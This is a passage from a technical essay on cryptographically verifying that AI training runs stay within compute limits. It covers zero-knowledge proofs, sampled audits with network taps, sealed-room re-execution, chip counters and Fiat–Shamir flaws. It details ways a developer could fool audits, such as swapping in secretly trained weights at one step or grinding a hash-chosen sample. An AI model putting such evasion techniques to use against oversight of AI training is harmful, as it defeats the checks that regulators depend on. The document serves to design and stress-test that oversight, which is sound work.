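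LoRA also lets the prover commit to the frozen weights once and reuse the commitment at every step. In pre-training, every weight changes at every step, so the prover needs a new commitment each time. Liang and colleagues found that a commitment takes 124 to 142 seconds of A100 time per billion parameters. For a model of Llama's size, that is 14 to 16 GPU-hours per step, or roughly 15 million GPU-hours over the whole run.

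By comparison, the training would take about 26 million GPU-hours if each GPU achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. New commitments to the weights alone would therefore take more than half as many GPU-hours as the training. If the prover also committed to Adam's two running averages, each as large as the weights, the commitments would take more GPU-hours than the training. This overhead is still small compared with a factor of 1,000, most of which comes from the intermediate values.

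### Proving less about the run

A developer can reduce the computation needed by proving a narrower claim. In *differentially private* training, for instance, the developer limits how much any one example can affect the gradient and adds random noise, so the finished model reveals little about individual examples. An auditor may only want to know that the developer took both steps.

This claim is narrower, but the proof still has to cover every step and needs a separate gradient for each example, where ordinary training needs only one for the whole batch. Liang and colleagues list a time of 100 hours for Confidential-DPproof, which proves this property for a logistic regression with 41,000 weights. The auditor has to stay online throughout because the proof is interactive. A newer system in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* handles models with up to 11.2 million weights and takes up to 8.5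 seconds per example on one processor core. At that rate, a batch of 64 examples could take nine minutes.

zkLLMPoT (Liang et al., October 2026) saves much more work by leaving out the training steps and proving only how well the finished model predicts the auditor's texts. This takes a single forward pass, with no gradients or weight updates.

For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds of proving time on an A100. They timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, rather than timing one complete proof. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the total was 41 to 59 seconds, more than half of it spent on softmax, and the proofs were 17 to 20 megabytes. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

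Proving time also rises slowly with model size. Across the models tested, it grew by a factor of only 8.3 while the number of parameters grew by a factor of 104. Committing to a model of Llama's size would take about 15 GPU-hours, less than a millionth of the time needed to train it. A proof about the finished model is therefore practical for frontier models, although it can't enforce a compute limit.

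### Proofs of inference

Proofs of inference have become much faster. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a 2026 result from the company Attestable, whose prover processes 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on a single H100. The proofs are 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes.

Attestable's prover covers 3.3 × 10¹² FLOP of model computation per second, assuming about 2 FLOP per weight per token. It covers about 50 times as much per second as zkLLM, partly because it runs on a newer GPU.

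This speed probably wouldn't carry over to training. Attestable works with 8-bit integer matrix products, which may not be accurate enough for training. Inference also uses the same weights for every request, so the prover can reuse its commitments and other preparation. And a GPU that serves one user at a time has spare arithmetic capacity for a prover because it spends much of its time reading weights from memory, while a well-run training cluster has little spare capacity.

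Training adds the backward pass and weight updates to the forward pass used in inference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as much harder to prove than inference because it is long-running, often random and dependent on stored state.

Even if a training proof reached Attestable's speed, proving a run would take about 120 times as much GPU time as the run itself. This assumes a GPU trains at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is about 120 times the rate at which Attestable's prover covers model computation.

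### Proving a run of 10²⁵ FLOP

At a 1,000-fold overhead, proving a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes as much machine time as 10²⁸ FLOP of training. That much compute is 1,000 times the European threshold and 100 times the American one.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the proof would take about 26 billion GPU-hours, or three million GPUs running for a year. At two dollars per GPU-hour, it would cost over $50 billion, compared with about $50 million for the training. VeriLoRA took 327 seconds to prove one step for a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens, or 0.16 seconds per token. Scaling this up in proportion to Llama's parameters and tokens gives a similar total, about 22 billion GPU-hours. This rough check could be too high, because proving time may grow more slowly than model size, or too low, because full training has gradients that LoRA leaves out.

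The computation used to make the proof wouldn't legally count towards the limit, because making a proof isn't training. Provers also mostly use integer arithmetic, which the EU's definition doesn't cover. In practice, though, a developer with enough GPUs to make this proof in a year could instead use them to train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, so the auditor would need evidence that it hadn't.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher back-of-the-envelope estimate of the overhead, about 500,000-fold. At that rate, proving a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take as much machine time as 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP of training.

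| Overhead | Basis | Machine time to prove a run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Attestable's speed for inference, applied to training | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 137 | VeriLoRA's timings for 3 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 1,000 | Round figure for LoRA steps | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 500,000 | Baker and colleagues' estimate | 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

These estimates can differ this much because they depend heavily on the proof method. VeriLoRA uses fixed-point numbers and sumcheck, so its work grows with the number of matrix entries rather than the number of multiplications. This saves a factor of about 1,600 for Llama's query projection. A proof that had to check every multiplication separately would lose that saving, and an overhead of 1,000 could rise to over a million. The estimates also depend on the baseline. VeriLoRA's overhead is a factor of 137 against one baseline and 11,100 against another.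 But even with the lowest overhead in the table, the proof would take far more compute than either legal threshold.

### A training step compared with a ballot

Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving floating-point training takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and the addition that follows it. One 16-million-token step of a Llama-sized run contains about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ such pairs, so proving its matrix products without sampling would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ constraints. Huber and colleagues' SNARK for a ballot with ten candidates has just over 100,000 constraints, so the step would need as many as 17 quadrillion ballots. At the speed they measured on a desktop computer, proving the step's matrix products would take about 2.5 billion years.

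The ballot proof also has low overhead. To encrypt a 0 or 1, the voter's device raises a number to a large power twice. To make the 0-or-1 proof, it does so six more times, four for the simulated branch and two for the real one. The proof therefore takes about three times as much computation as the encryption, compared with roughly a thousand times for a LoRA step. Cryptographers designed the ballot proof for the kind of arithmetic that the encryption uses, while a training proof has to translate GPU arithmetic into a very different kind.

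Faster hardware would help, but the gains would have to be very large. If proving takes 1,000 times as much compute as training, engineers would have to reduce that by a factor of 10,000 to keep the proof below a tenth of the training compute. One recent system, TensorZKP, uses the GPU's matrix units for field arithmetic and reports a 36-fold gain over an ordinary GPU prover. If the whole gain carried over to training, proving would still take about 28 times as much compute as training.

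In practice, much of such a gain can disappear. Another system, Chimera, made sumcheck eight times faster, but the whole proof became only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster because the commitments then took most of the time. Of the twenty accelerator designs in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, only three had been tested on neural networks, all for image recognition. Chips built only for proving would also help an auditor because a developer couldn't use them to train a larger model.

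Peigné and colleagues propose proving only a random sample of the computation, an approach that doesn't rely on gains of this size. They estimate that it would keep the overhead below 10%.

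## Checking sampled steps against outside evidence

A developer that commits to every step of a training run before an auditor picks a few at random only has to prove those few. The developer can't predict which steps the auditor will pick, so cheating at any step risks discovery. ElectionGuard relies on the same principle when voters challenge ballots, since a device that can't predict the challenges risks being caught if it encrypts any ballot incorrectly.

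### Re-running parts of a logged run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early version of this idea without zero-knowledge proofs. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps, along with the training settings, a list of the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. Later, a verifier loads the weights from step t, repeats the next k steps and compares the result with the weights saved at step t + k. Rounding on GPUs makes small differences unavoidable, so the verifier accepts any result within a set tolerance.

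To save work, the verifier reruns only the training segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. It chooses these because a forged log is likely to contain jumps, while honest training mostly changes the weights in small steps.

Jia and colleagues were addressing ownership disputes and outsourced training, in which a cheat might claim credit for training it hasn't done. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that cheats could forge acceptable logs with less computation than training, largely because of the tolerance. They suggested commitments as a possible remedy. The verifier also sees the weights and data for the steps it re-runs, which a developer with trade secrets would not accept.

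*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the method to rules on large training runs. A developer that breaks such a rule already has a genuine log of the forbidden run, and it may be willing to spend more than the original cost of training to forge one that shows no violation. Shavit therefore adds evidence from outside the log. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of it. An inspector who later reads this hash can demand a *training transcript* (the data in order, the settings and the saved weights) that leads to weights with the same hash. The moments must be random, or the developer could load different weights just before each copy.

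To keep the transcript secret, Shavit proposes that the two sides re-run parts of it on a small cluster that both trust, with no outside connection. Shavit left open how to make transcript checks both efficient and provably hard to fool.

### A design that combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs

In June 2026, Peigné and colleagues published a design that also uses a committed record and random checks. It replaces the trusted cluster with zero-knowledge proofs and the chip's own log with a recording of network traffic.

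Before training, the developer commits to a procedure file that fixes the operations and their dimensions, the number format, the order of addition, the random seeds and the rule for choosing batches. The developer keeps the file private and publishes a single hash that covers the file and the Merkle roots of the data and the initial weights. For a compute limit, it also publishes and commits to a maximum, such as 10²⁶ FLOP.

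The auditor then picks random examples from the committed data. The developer trains on them for one step, starting from the committed initial weights, and proves that it followed the procedure file. The developer couldn't have prepared this step in advance, so the proof shows that the file describes a working training system.

At every training step, the developer's GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays in each layer, including the layer's input and output. A *network tap*, which the auditor has installed on the cables between machines, hashes the traffic. The developer links both sets of hashes into one chain, so it can't later change a step without changing every later link in the chain.

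After training, the auditor signs the end of the chain and reveals a random seed that determines which steps, layers and entries the developer must prove. The auditor committed to this seed before training began, so it can't change the seed after seeing the record. The developer can't learn the seed before the record is final, so it can't limit its cheating to places the auditor won't check.

As a small example, suppose a network runs on two machines. The first machine multiplies the inputs (1, 2) by the weights (3, 4), gets 11, applies ReLU, which leaves 11 unchanged, and sends the result to the second machine. If the auditor's seed selects this entry, the developer repeats the step and puts the numbers into the witness. The proof then checks four things:

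1. The inputs, the weights and the result 11 belong to the Merkle trees that the developer committed to for this step.
2. 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 gives 11 under the GPU's rounding rules and the declared order of addition.
3. ReLU turns 11 into 11.
4. The number 11 appears at the right place in the message that the tap hashed.

The auditor learns that the checks succeeded without seeing any of the numbers. In a real model, the proof covers thousands of entries in each matrix product, and each entry is a sum of thousands of terms.

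The fourth check needs a second hash function. A tap has to keep up with at least 400 gigabits per second, which is feasible in hardware with SHA-256. But proving a Merkle path with 20 layers takes about 150,000 constraints with SHA-256. The developer therefore uses Poseidon for its own arrays, a hash function designed for proofs that needs about a hundredth as many constraints.

The proof of each sampled step also updates the compute counter and checks it against the published maximum. The procedure file fixes the work per step, so the total is only as reliable as the step count, which the auditor can check against the tap's record.

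### How much a random sample can catch

Suppose a fraction f of the entries in an array are wrong. A random entry is correct with probability 1 − f, so k random entries all turn out to be correct with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ.

Suppose 1% of the entries in an array are wrong. To keep the probability of missing the error at or below 10⁻²⁰, the auditor has to sample at least k = ln(10²⁰) / −ln(0.99) entries, which rounds up to 4,583. Peigné and colleagues use the approximation ln(10²⁰) / 0.01, which gives 4,605. The required number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the array. For 2,048 tokens, the output of Llama's query projection has about 34 million entries, so the proof covers about one entry in 7,300.

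The same formula applies to steps. If 1% of the steps are wrong and the auditor samples 1,000, it misses all the wrong ones with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 23,000.

Peigné and colleagues combine these risks in a soundness bound. In slightly simplified form, the probability that the auditor accepts a false record is at most

(1 − a)ᴷ + K × [(1 − b)ᴸ + L × N × (1 − f)ᵏ] + ε.

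Here a is the fraction of steps that are wrong and K is the number of steps sampled. Within a wrong step, b is the fraction of layers that are wrong and L is the number of layers sampled. N is the number of matrix products checked in each layer, and ε covers failures of the cryptography, such as a forged signature.

If the auditor checks all 126 layers of each sampled step, it can't miss a wrong layer, so (1 − b)ᴸ drops out. With 21 matrix products per layer and 4,605 entries checked in each product, the rest of the middle term comes to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Nearly all the remaining risk is that the auditor's sample misses the incorrect steps.

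This risk is much larger when the developer cheats in only a few steps. In a run of 975,000 steps, 1,000 random samples include a particular step only about 0.1% of the time, and one bad step may be enough to cheat. For example, the developer could secretly train a better model with weights V, swap V in for the current weights at some point in the declared run, and then continue to train honestly. Every step except the swap would be correct. Generating the initial weights from a public seed wouldn't prevent this, because V enters later. The tap would record traffic from the new weights, but nobody would compare it with the procedure file unless the auditor sampled the swap step.

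An auditor could also use Jia and colleagues' rule and check the steps with the largest weight changes, if the developer proved the size of each change. This would probably expose a sudden swap. But a change spread over 100 steps might escape this check, and 1,000 random samples would include one of those steps only about 10% of the time.

### Finding a run that is larger than declared

Peigné and colleagues argue that a few targeted checks are enough for compute limits. They consider a developer that declares a small run but trains a larger model, uses more data or takes more steps.

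A model with wider layers than declared has larger weight matrices, so its Merkle tree has a different shape from the one the procedure file implies. Opening a single weight at its declared position would reveal this. If the model has extra layers, the gradients in the committed record don't match those of the declared model, because the error was backpropagated through layers that the file omits. Extra steps produce extra messages between machines, which the auditor can count on the tap and compare with the declared number of steps, without any cryptographic proof.

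To detect extra data, the auditor opens the inputs of randomly chosen steps. If the developer trained on α times as much data as it committed to, only 1/α of the inputs come from the committed data. The chance that Q random openings all find committed data is (1/α)^Q, so the auditor detects the excess with probability

1 − α^(−Q).

With twice the declared data, seven openings give 1 − 1/128, or about 99.2%. Smaller excesses need more openings.

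| Actual data compared with declared data | Openings for at least 99% detection |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 |
| 2 times | 7 |
| 1.1 times | 49 |
| 1.01 times | 463 |

These checks work well against a developer that understates the run on the tapped network. They don't help against the weight swap, where the declared model, data and number of steps can all be accurate. The extra computation went into V, which the developer could have trained earlier or on other machines.

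### Measured and projected costs

Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost of auditing a Llama-sized run with a budget of $100 million, but they measured only the overhead of deterministic software, on a much smaller model.

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic software | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measured with Llama 7B on eight GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Projected |
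| Proof of one sampled full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or $14,000 | Projected |
| Audit of compute only | $15,000–25,000 | Projected |
| General audit with a mix of checks | $326,000, or 0.33% | Projected |
| Total with the general audit | 2–10% | Mostly projected |

The seven-hour figure is based on an estimated 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints for a full step and an assumed speed of a million constraints per second on each GPU. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that this speed may be optimistic for floating-point arithmetic.

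The $326,000 total and the one-in-23,000 risk of missing bad steps come from different audits. The $326,000 audit proves only ten full steps. If 1% of steps were bad, ten random steps would miss all of them 90% of the time. The audit also includes 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 checks of one layer in one direction, and 100 checks of six consecutive layers. Together, these would almost certainly catch a developer whose bad steps were wrong throughout. But if each bad step had only one wrong matrix product, the whole audit would have about a one-in-six chance of finding an error. Reducing the risk to one in 23,000 requires proving 1,000 full steps, which would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. Proving all 975,000 steps would rule out an unnoticed swap, but would cost almost $14 billion.

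These figures are probably too low for the largest runs, because the estimate for a full step assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. The gradient for a weight adds up a contribution from every token in the batch. With 16 million tokens, checking one gradient entry takes 16 million multiplications instead of 2,048. The proof for a full step would need more than 200 times as many constraints and take about two months on the same 1,024 GPUs. The developer could reduce the work by committing to partial sums and letting the auditor sample those, but the sample could then miss errors in the partial sums too.

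Storage raises a similar problem. Each copy of Llama's weights takes up 810 gigabytes, and Peigné and colleagues allow for storing the latest 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. But if the auditor reveals its seed only at the end, the auditor could ask about any step, and keeping the weights from all 975,000 steps would take about 790 petabytes. The developer could instead recreate old steps from occasional checkpoints, or the auditor could divide the run into periods and reveal a separate seed after each one, though the soundness bound doesn't cover using separate seeds.

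### What the proof takes from outside

The tap links the training record to a particular group of machines. Without it, a developer could train a small model on a few machines, commit to every step honestly, and present this record as the work of its whole cluster. All the proofs would be valid, because every number in the record would be correct.

The auditor therefore has to trust that the tap hashes the real traffic and that no cable bypasses it. The tap uses a secret key, because otherwise the auditor could guess what the traffic contained and test each guess against the published hashes. In the basic design, the developer may know this key, but the auditor must not, even though the auditor supplies the tap. The security analysis doesn't cover a tap that is rigged to help the developer or that the developer takes over.

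A suitable tap doesn't exist yet. Commercial taps can copy traffic, but Peigné and colleagues want an open design that anyone can inspect and that can hash traffic at full speed. They also need a fixed way to match the traffic to the developer's arrays, because Nvidia's communication software, NCCL, divides numbers into messages differently depending on its settings, and many messages contain partial sums instead of finished results. The tap would also miss traffic between GPUs in the same machine. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest programmable network cards that sign their own hashes, but the auditor would then have to trust the card's manufacturer and firmware.

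Another gap is that the main theorem starts from the committed initial weights and doesn't prove where they came from. Peigné and colleagues leave a proof of randomness to a later extension, which would need an exact public definition of how software generates the weights.

The design also covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router network chooses which groups of weights process each token. The procedure file can't list these choices in advance, so the developer would have to commit to them at every step and prove that the router made them. In reinforcement learning, a model often trains on text that it has just produced, so the developer can't commit to the data beforehand. The developer could commit to the random seeds and prove that the model produced the text, but this adds a proof of inference to the proof of training.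 Runs that span several data centres need taps on cables that different organisations may control.

Peigné and colleagues expect to add these cases without redesigning the system. They also acknowledge that frontier models increasingly depend on mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, so a version limited to dense pre-training would miss much of what regulators care about.

A Llama-sized run is expected to have 100 to 1,000 silent chip faults, which could make an honest developer fail. If each fault affects a different step, a sample of 1,000 steps has a 10% to 64% chance of including at least one faulty step. Under the proposed rules, the auditor must reject the run if the developer can't open a sampled value. Peigné and colleagues say that distinguishing faults from deliberate deviations is an open problem.

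In June 2026, Peigné and colleagues estimated that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. That timeline depends on progress on thirteen open problems, including the missing proof of the backward pass. If that proof turned out to be infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

### Re-running samples in a sealed room

An auditor can also check secret computation without zero-knowledge proofs. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes re-running random samples of the computation in a sealed room, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature enough to become the better choice.

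Cankaya envisions an agreement between rival countries, each with excellent hackers. Taps hash the traffic of the monitored machines and send the auditor only the hashes, while the developer keeps the traffic. When the auditor challenges a random selection of hashes, the developer sends the underlying data to a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three computers with different hardware and software, including one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party.

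Each computer checks the data against the hashes and re-runs the computation. Nothing leaves the room unless all three computers agree, and the output can be as short as a confirmation of the challenged hashes. Optical splitters give both sides a copy of everything that leaves. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, and inspectors can check it under a microscope.

The trusted computers can be fairly simple. Each can send the inputs to an ordinary GPU and compare the GPU's answer with the developer's claimed result. The GPU would never receive the claimed result, so a sabotaged one couldn't copy it.

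Cankaya uses several computers because rival countries are unlikely to agree on one chip that both trust. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and such changes are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

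Re-running a step is far cheaper than proving it. A Llama-sized run takes about 26 million GPU-hours, or 27 per step, so re-running a full step on each of three computers would cost about $160 in GPU time. This would check every entry for all 16 million tokens. The $14 million needed for 1,000 zero-knowledge proofs would pay for re-running about 9% of the steps three times each, which would raise the chance of catching a one-step swap from 0.1% to about 9%. Building and guarding the room would cost extra, and the computers would run more slowly if they had to reproduce a different GPU's rounding.

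In return, the developer has to let a computer controlled by its rival process its weights and data. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from this room could matter. The auditor's computer could deliberately leak one bit by disagreeing with the others, because the missing result would itself be a signal. The two sides would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate before investigating. They would also depend on guards, sensors and inspections to prevent tampering with the equipment.

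Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for this room, because none of the auditor's devices would handle the secret data. But they wouldn't replace the taps, the guards around the data centre or the random challenges. Cankaya's taps are better suited to inference than to training, because a few hundred GPUs running inference can work as a closed group that exchanges mainly text and files with the outside. A training run can spread over a whole cluster, so the auditor would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the much faster links inside it.

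Peigné and colleagues' design needs taps on those faster links. Cankaya expects the taps would probably have to sample the optical signal instead of recording all of it, and notes that engineers are still testing whether they can split signals this fast without disrupting them. With only a sample, the auditor would lose the exact message count that is supposed to reveal extra steps.

Sampled zero-knowledge proofs may already be practical for inference. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. At the speed of zkLLM, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 random requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If all the proofs passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. That share may be tolerable for many rules on how people use a model, but in training, a much smaller share of bad steps can replace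 the whole model.

### Chips that measure their own work

The most direct evidence that a training run stayed within a compute limit would come from chips that count their own operations. The count would include everything a chip did, even work the developer didn't declare, so it could show that the developer did *at most* a certain amount of work on those chips.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence if the chip's owner is dishonest, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari describes two more secure designs. One spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which uses up a licensed allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of the H100's area. The other puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors all instructions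 and data going to and from the AI chip. Nobody has measured how much this second design would slow the chip down.

Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and that it would take four more years before enough of them are in use. Peigné and colleagues estimate six to ten years for custom chips that regulators could rely on. But Ansari places cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature options, so an auditor can't count on either the chips or the proofs being ready first.

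An auditor who relies on these chips has to trust their designer, the factory and whoever signs the firmware. Shavit reports that hardware-security experts generally expect an owner with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat a chip's protections. But most of these attacks damage the chip, so inspectors could examine a random sample for signs of tampering. The developer also has to trust the firmware, which can read the developer's model weights. In an agreement between countries, both kinds of trust would be hardest for the side whose rival designed the chips.

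## What is lost when the proof must be non-interactive

In the audit designs above, an auditor asks questions that the developer can't predict. Elections don't need anyone in this role because the voter's device computes its own challenge with a hash. The device sends a single message, which anyone can check at any time without contacting the voter.

Cortier and Kremer (2012), in *D4.3 Results on a real life case study*, call an election *universally verifiable* if anyone can check that the outcome matches the ballots on the bulletin board. Observers usually have to accept the hardware and software used to run the election, but they can repeat the check on different machines with software from different parties, so one corrupt checking program can't hide fraud from everyone.

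If a proof of training were a single message, regulators in the EU, California and New York could all check the same file, and check it again years later. A record of an interactive proof is easy to forge, so a government that reads another country's audit record has to trust that the auditor and the developer didn't invent it together.

The drawback is that others can copy a message that anyone can check. Cortier and Kremer describe an attack on Helios 2.0 in which a voter resubmits someone else's encrypted ballot, along with its proof. If Alice, Bob and Mallory are the only voters and Mallory copies Alice's ballot, the candidate with at least two votes must be Alice's choice. Mallory doesn't need to know what the ballot contains, and can alter the copy so that it doesn't look like a duplicate. A developer could similarly submit another company's commitments and proof as its own. To prevent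 this, the hash should cover the developer's name and a registration number for the run, so that the proof fails under any other name.

### How the Fiat–Shamir transform works

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published their method in 1986. The prover computes the challenge as

c = H(statement, first messages),

where H is a hash function. The verifier later recomputes the same hash. If the prover changes anything in the statement or the first messages, it gets a new and unrelated challenge.

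The earlier sumcheck example shows why the prover mustn't know the challenge before choosing the polynomial. The correct total was 50, the polynomial was 18 + 12x + 2x², and the challenge was 5. A prover who knew this challenge in advance could claim a total of 51 and send 23 + x + 4x². This polynomial passes the first check, because its values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 28, which add up to 51. It also passes the second, because both polynomials equal 128 at x = 5. When the challenge is a hash of the polynomial, the prover has to choose the polynomial first.

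However, the prover can retry as often as it likes. A live verifier would notice thousands of failed attempts, but nobody sees a prover discard a hash. If a cheating prover passes one attempt with probability ε, it passes at least one of N attempts with probability up to about N × ε. The forty-round square-root protocol has a soundness error of about one in a trillion, which is low enough for a live exchange. But a computer can make a trillion attempts, so a non-interactive version needs more rounds, perhaps 128. The ballot proof's 256-bit challenge keeps it safe, since even 2⁸⁰ attempts would succeed with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁷⁶.

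This analysis treats H as a perfectly random function, an idealisation called the *random oracle model*. A real hash function is a public program that anyone can study and run. *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that such models can make cryptographers confident in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

### Leaving the statement out of the hash

The first known failure in voting came from a simpler mistake. In 2012, David Bernhard, Olivier Pereira and Bogdan Warinschi showed that the voting system Helios computed the challenge by hashing the proof's first messages but not the ciphertext they referred to. A cheating prover could therefore obtain the challenge first and then construct a ciphertext to fit it.

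We can show how with the small numbers from the ballot example, p = 23, g = 2 and h = 8. The cheat wants a Chaum–Pedersen proof that a ciphertext contains 1.

1. The cheat picks the first messages A = 9 and B = 4. Suppose their hash gives the challenge c = 4.
2. The cheat picks the response s = 10.
3. The first checking equation, g¹⁰ = A × α⁴, requires α⁴ = 12 / 9 = 9, so α = 16.
4. The second, h¹⁰ = B × (β / g)⁴, requires (β / g)⁴ = 3 / 4 = 18, so β / g = 13 and β = 3.

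The ciphertext (16, 3) passes both checks, but it contains 7 votes. When the trustees decrypt it, they compute 16³ = 2 and 3 / 2 = 13 = g⁷. If the hash had covered α and β, the cheater would have had to choose them before learning the challenge.

The cheat can't choose the 7, because it depends on the hash. At full size, it would be a random number of about 256 bits. The trustees couldn't find the total in any table, so the count would never finish. Bernhard and colleagues showed that a similar attack works on the 0-or-1 proof, and that dishonest participants could change the result in some circumstances.

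The flaw spread to programs built on Helios. In *Verifiability of Helios Mixnet*, Smyth found it in two systems that shuffle encrypted votes instead of adding them. The first system was derived from Helios 3.1.4, and the second was derived from the first. Smyth also proved that including the statement in the hash makes the scheme verifiable.

In 2022, security researchers found that several implementations of modern proof systems left parts of the statement out of the hash that generates the challenge, which let cheats forge proofs. Programmers have more chances to make this mistake in a proof of training, because the statement has more parts. The hash has to cover the procedure, the limit, the seed and the commitments to the data and weights. If it leaves any of them out, the developer might be able to change that part after seeing the challenge.

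### Programs that compute their own challenge

In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on a standard proof system based on the layer-by-layer GKR protocol. The attack works with any hash function, even when the hash covers everything.

The attack works because the hash is itself a program, so the computation being proved can include it. Khovratovich and colleagues built a program that computes the verifier's challenge, then produces an output that differs from the claimed one but agrees with it at that challenge, much as the false polynomial above agrees with the true one at 5. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it still gives the same outputs but lets the prover "prove" an output of its choice. An auditor therefore couldn't find the problem by testing the program.

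In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but doubts it will lead to practical attacks. He thinks it extends a known problem to situations that are "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)".

The risk for a proof of training depends on who writes the program. A developer that could submit its own constraints might hide such a computation among billions of others. The procedure file in Peigné and colleagues' design leaves much less room to hide one. Ballot proofs are safe from this attack because they don't use GKR and election officials fix the relation in advance.

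One defence is to use a hash too complex for the proved computation to evaluate. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed combining the hash with a proof of work, a deliberately laborious calculation, for a similar purpose. But a recursive proof has to evaluate the hash, because each new proof includes a check of the previous one. Designers therefore can't simply exclude the hash from the proved computation if they want to combine thousands of training steps into one short proof.

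### Repeated attempts against a hash-chosen sample

Losing the live auditor weakens sampling much more. If 1% of the steps are wrong and the auditor samples 1,000, the chance of missing all the wrong steps is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. Peigné and colleagues point out that this holds only if the auditor chooses the sample after the developer has committed to its record.

Suppose the developer instead derives the sample from a hash of its own commitments. It can then cheat as follows.

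1. It finishes the run, with 1% of the steps wrong, and hashes the end of its record to get a list of 1,000 steps.
2. If the list contains a wrong step, it changes something harmless, such as the random string in its last commitment, and hashes again.
3. When a list contains only correct steps, it publishes that version and proves those steps honestly.

This takes about 23,000 attempts on average, and 107,000 attempts are enough 99% of the time. Each attempt needs at most a few hundred hashes, so a laptop could finish in seconds. Everyone who checked the proof would then accept it.

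To make repeated attempts hopeless, the developer must prove enough steps to reduce the chance of a miss to about 2⁻¹²⁸. The costs below use Peigné and colleagues' projection of $14,000 per step for a Llama-sized run.

| Wrong steps | Average attempts to beat a sample of 1,000 | Steps to prove for a miss probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,000 | 8,800 | $120 million |
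| 0.1% | 3 | 89,000 | $1.2 billion |
| One step | 1 | All 975,000 | $14 billion |

Even the cheapest of these costs more than the $100 million training budget. A hash-chosen sample gives almost no protection against a developer that swaps in secretly trained weights at a single step. Even if the developer had to prove half of all the steps, at a cost of about $7 billion, it would need only two attempts on average to find a sample that omits the swap.

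The samples within each step must also be larger, because even a miss probability of 10⁻²⁰ for each matrix product isn't small enough. The 16,384 GPUs that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B could make 10²⁰ attempts in about a week if each made ten billion a second. Raising the sample from 4,605 to about 8,800 entries would fix this, but would almost double the work for most of the proof.

### Random choices that the developer can't repeat

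Peigné and colleagues prevent repeated attempts by having the auditor keep the seed hidden. Once the auditor reveals it, anyone can check that the developer proved the right steps. The public still has to trust that the auditor didn't give the developer the seed before the record was final.

Several auditors could each commit to a seed and combine the seeds at the end, so that one honest auditor would be enough to keep the sample unpredictable. But the last auditor to reveal a seed could work out the sample before doing so. An auditor working with the developer could then withhold its seed whenever the sample included a wrong step. The rules would need to treat a refusal as a failed audit, or at least not allow the developer another attempt.

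A *public randomness beacon*, a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times, would remove the need for secret seeds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that publishes 512 random bits every minute. The developer would publish the end of its record by a deadline, and a beacon value published after the deadline would select the steps.

A beacon works only if the developer gets one attempt. A developer that could withdraw its record and resubmit it every minute would make its 23,000 attempts in 16 days. It could also register thousands of slightly different versions before the same deadline and complete only the lucky one. Regulators would therefore need a public register that accepts only one final record per run and reliably shows when it arrived.

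With either method, anyone can check the finished proof without questioning the developer, so most of the practical benefit of non-interaction remains. The audit is still technically interactive, because the developer has to publish its record, wait for an outside random value and then respond. Its soundness also depends on the auditor or the beacon. A developer could do without the outside random value only by proving every step, or enough steps to make repeated attempts hopeless.

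### Trusted setups and missing constraints

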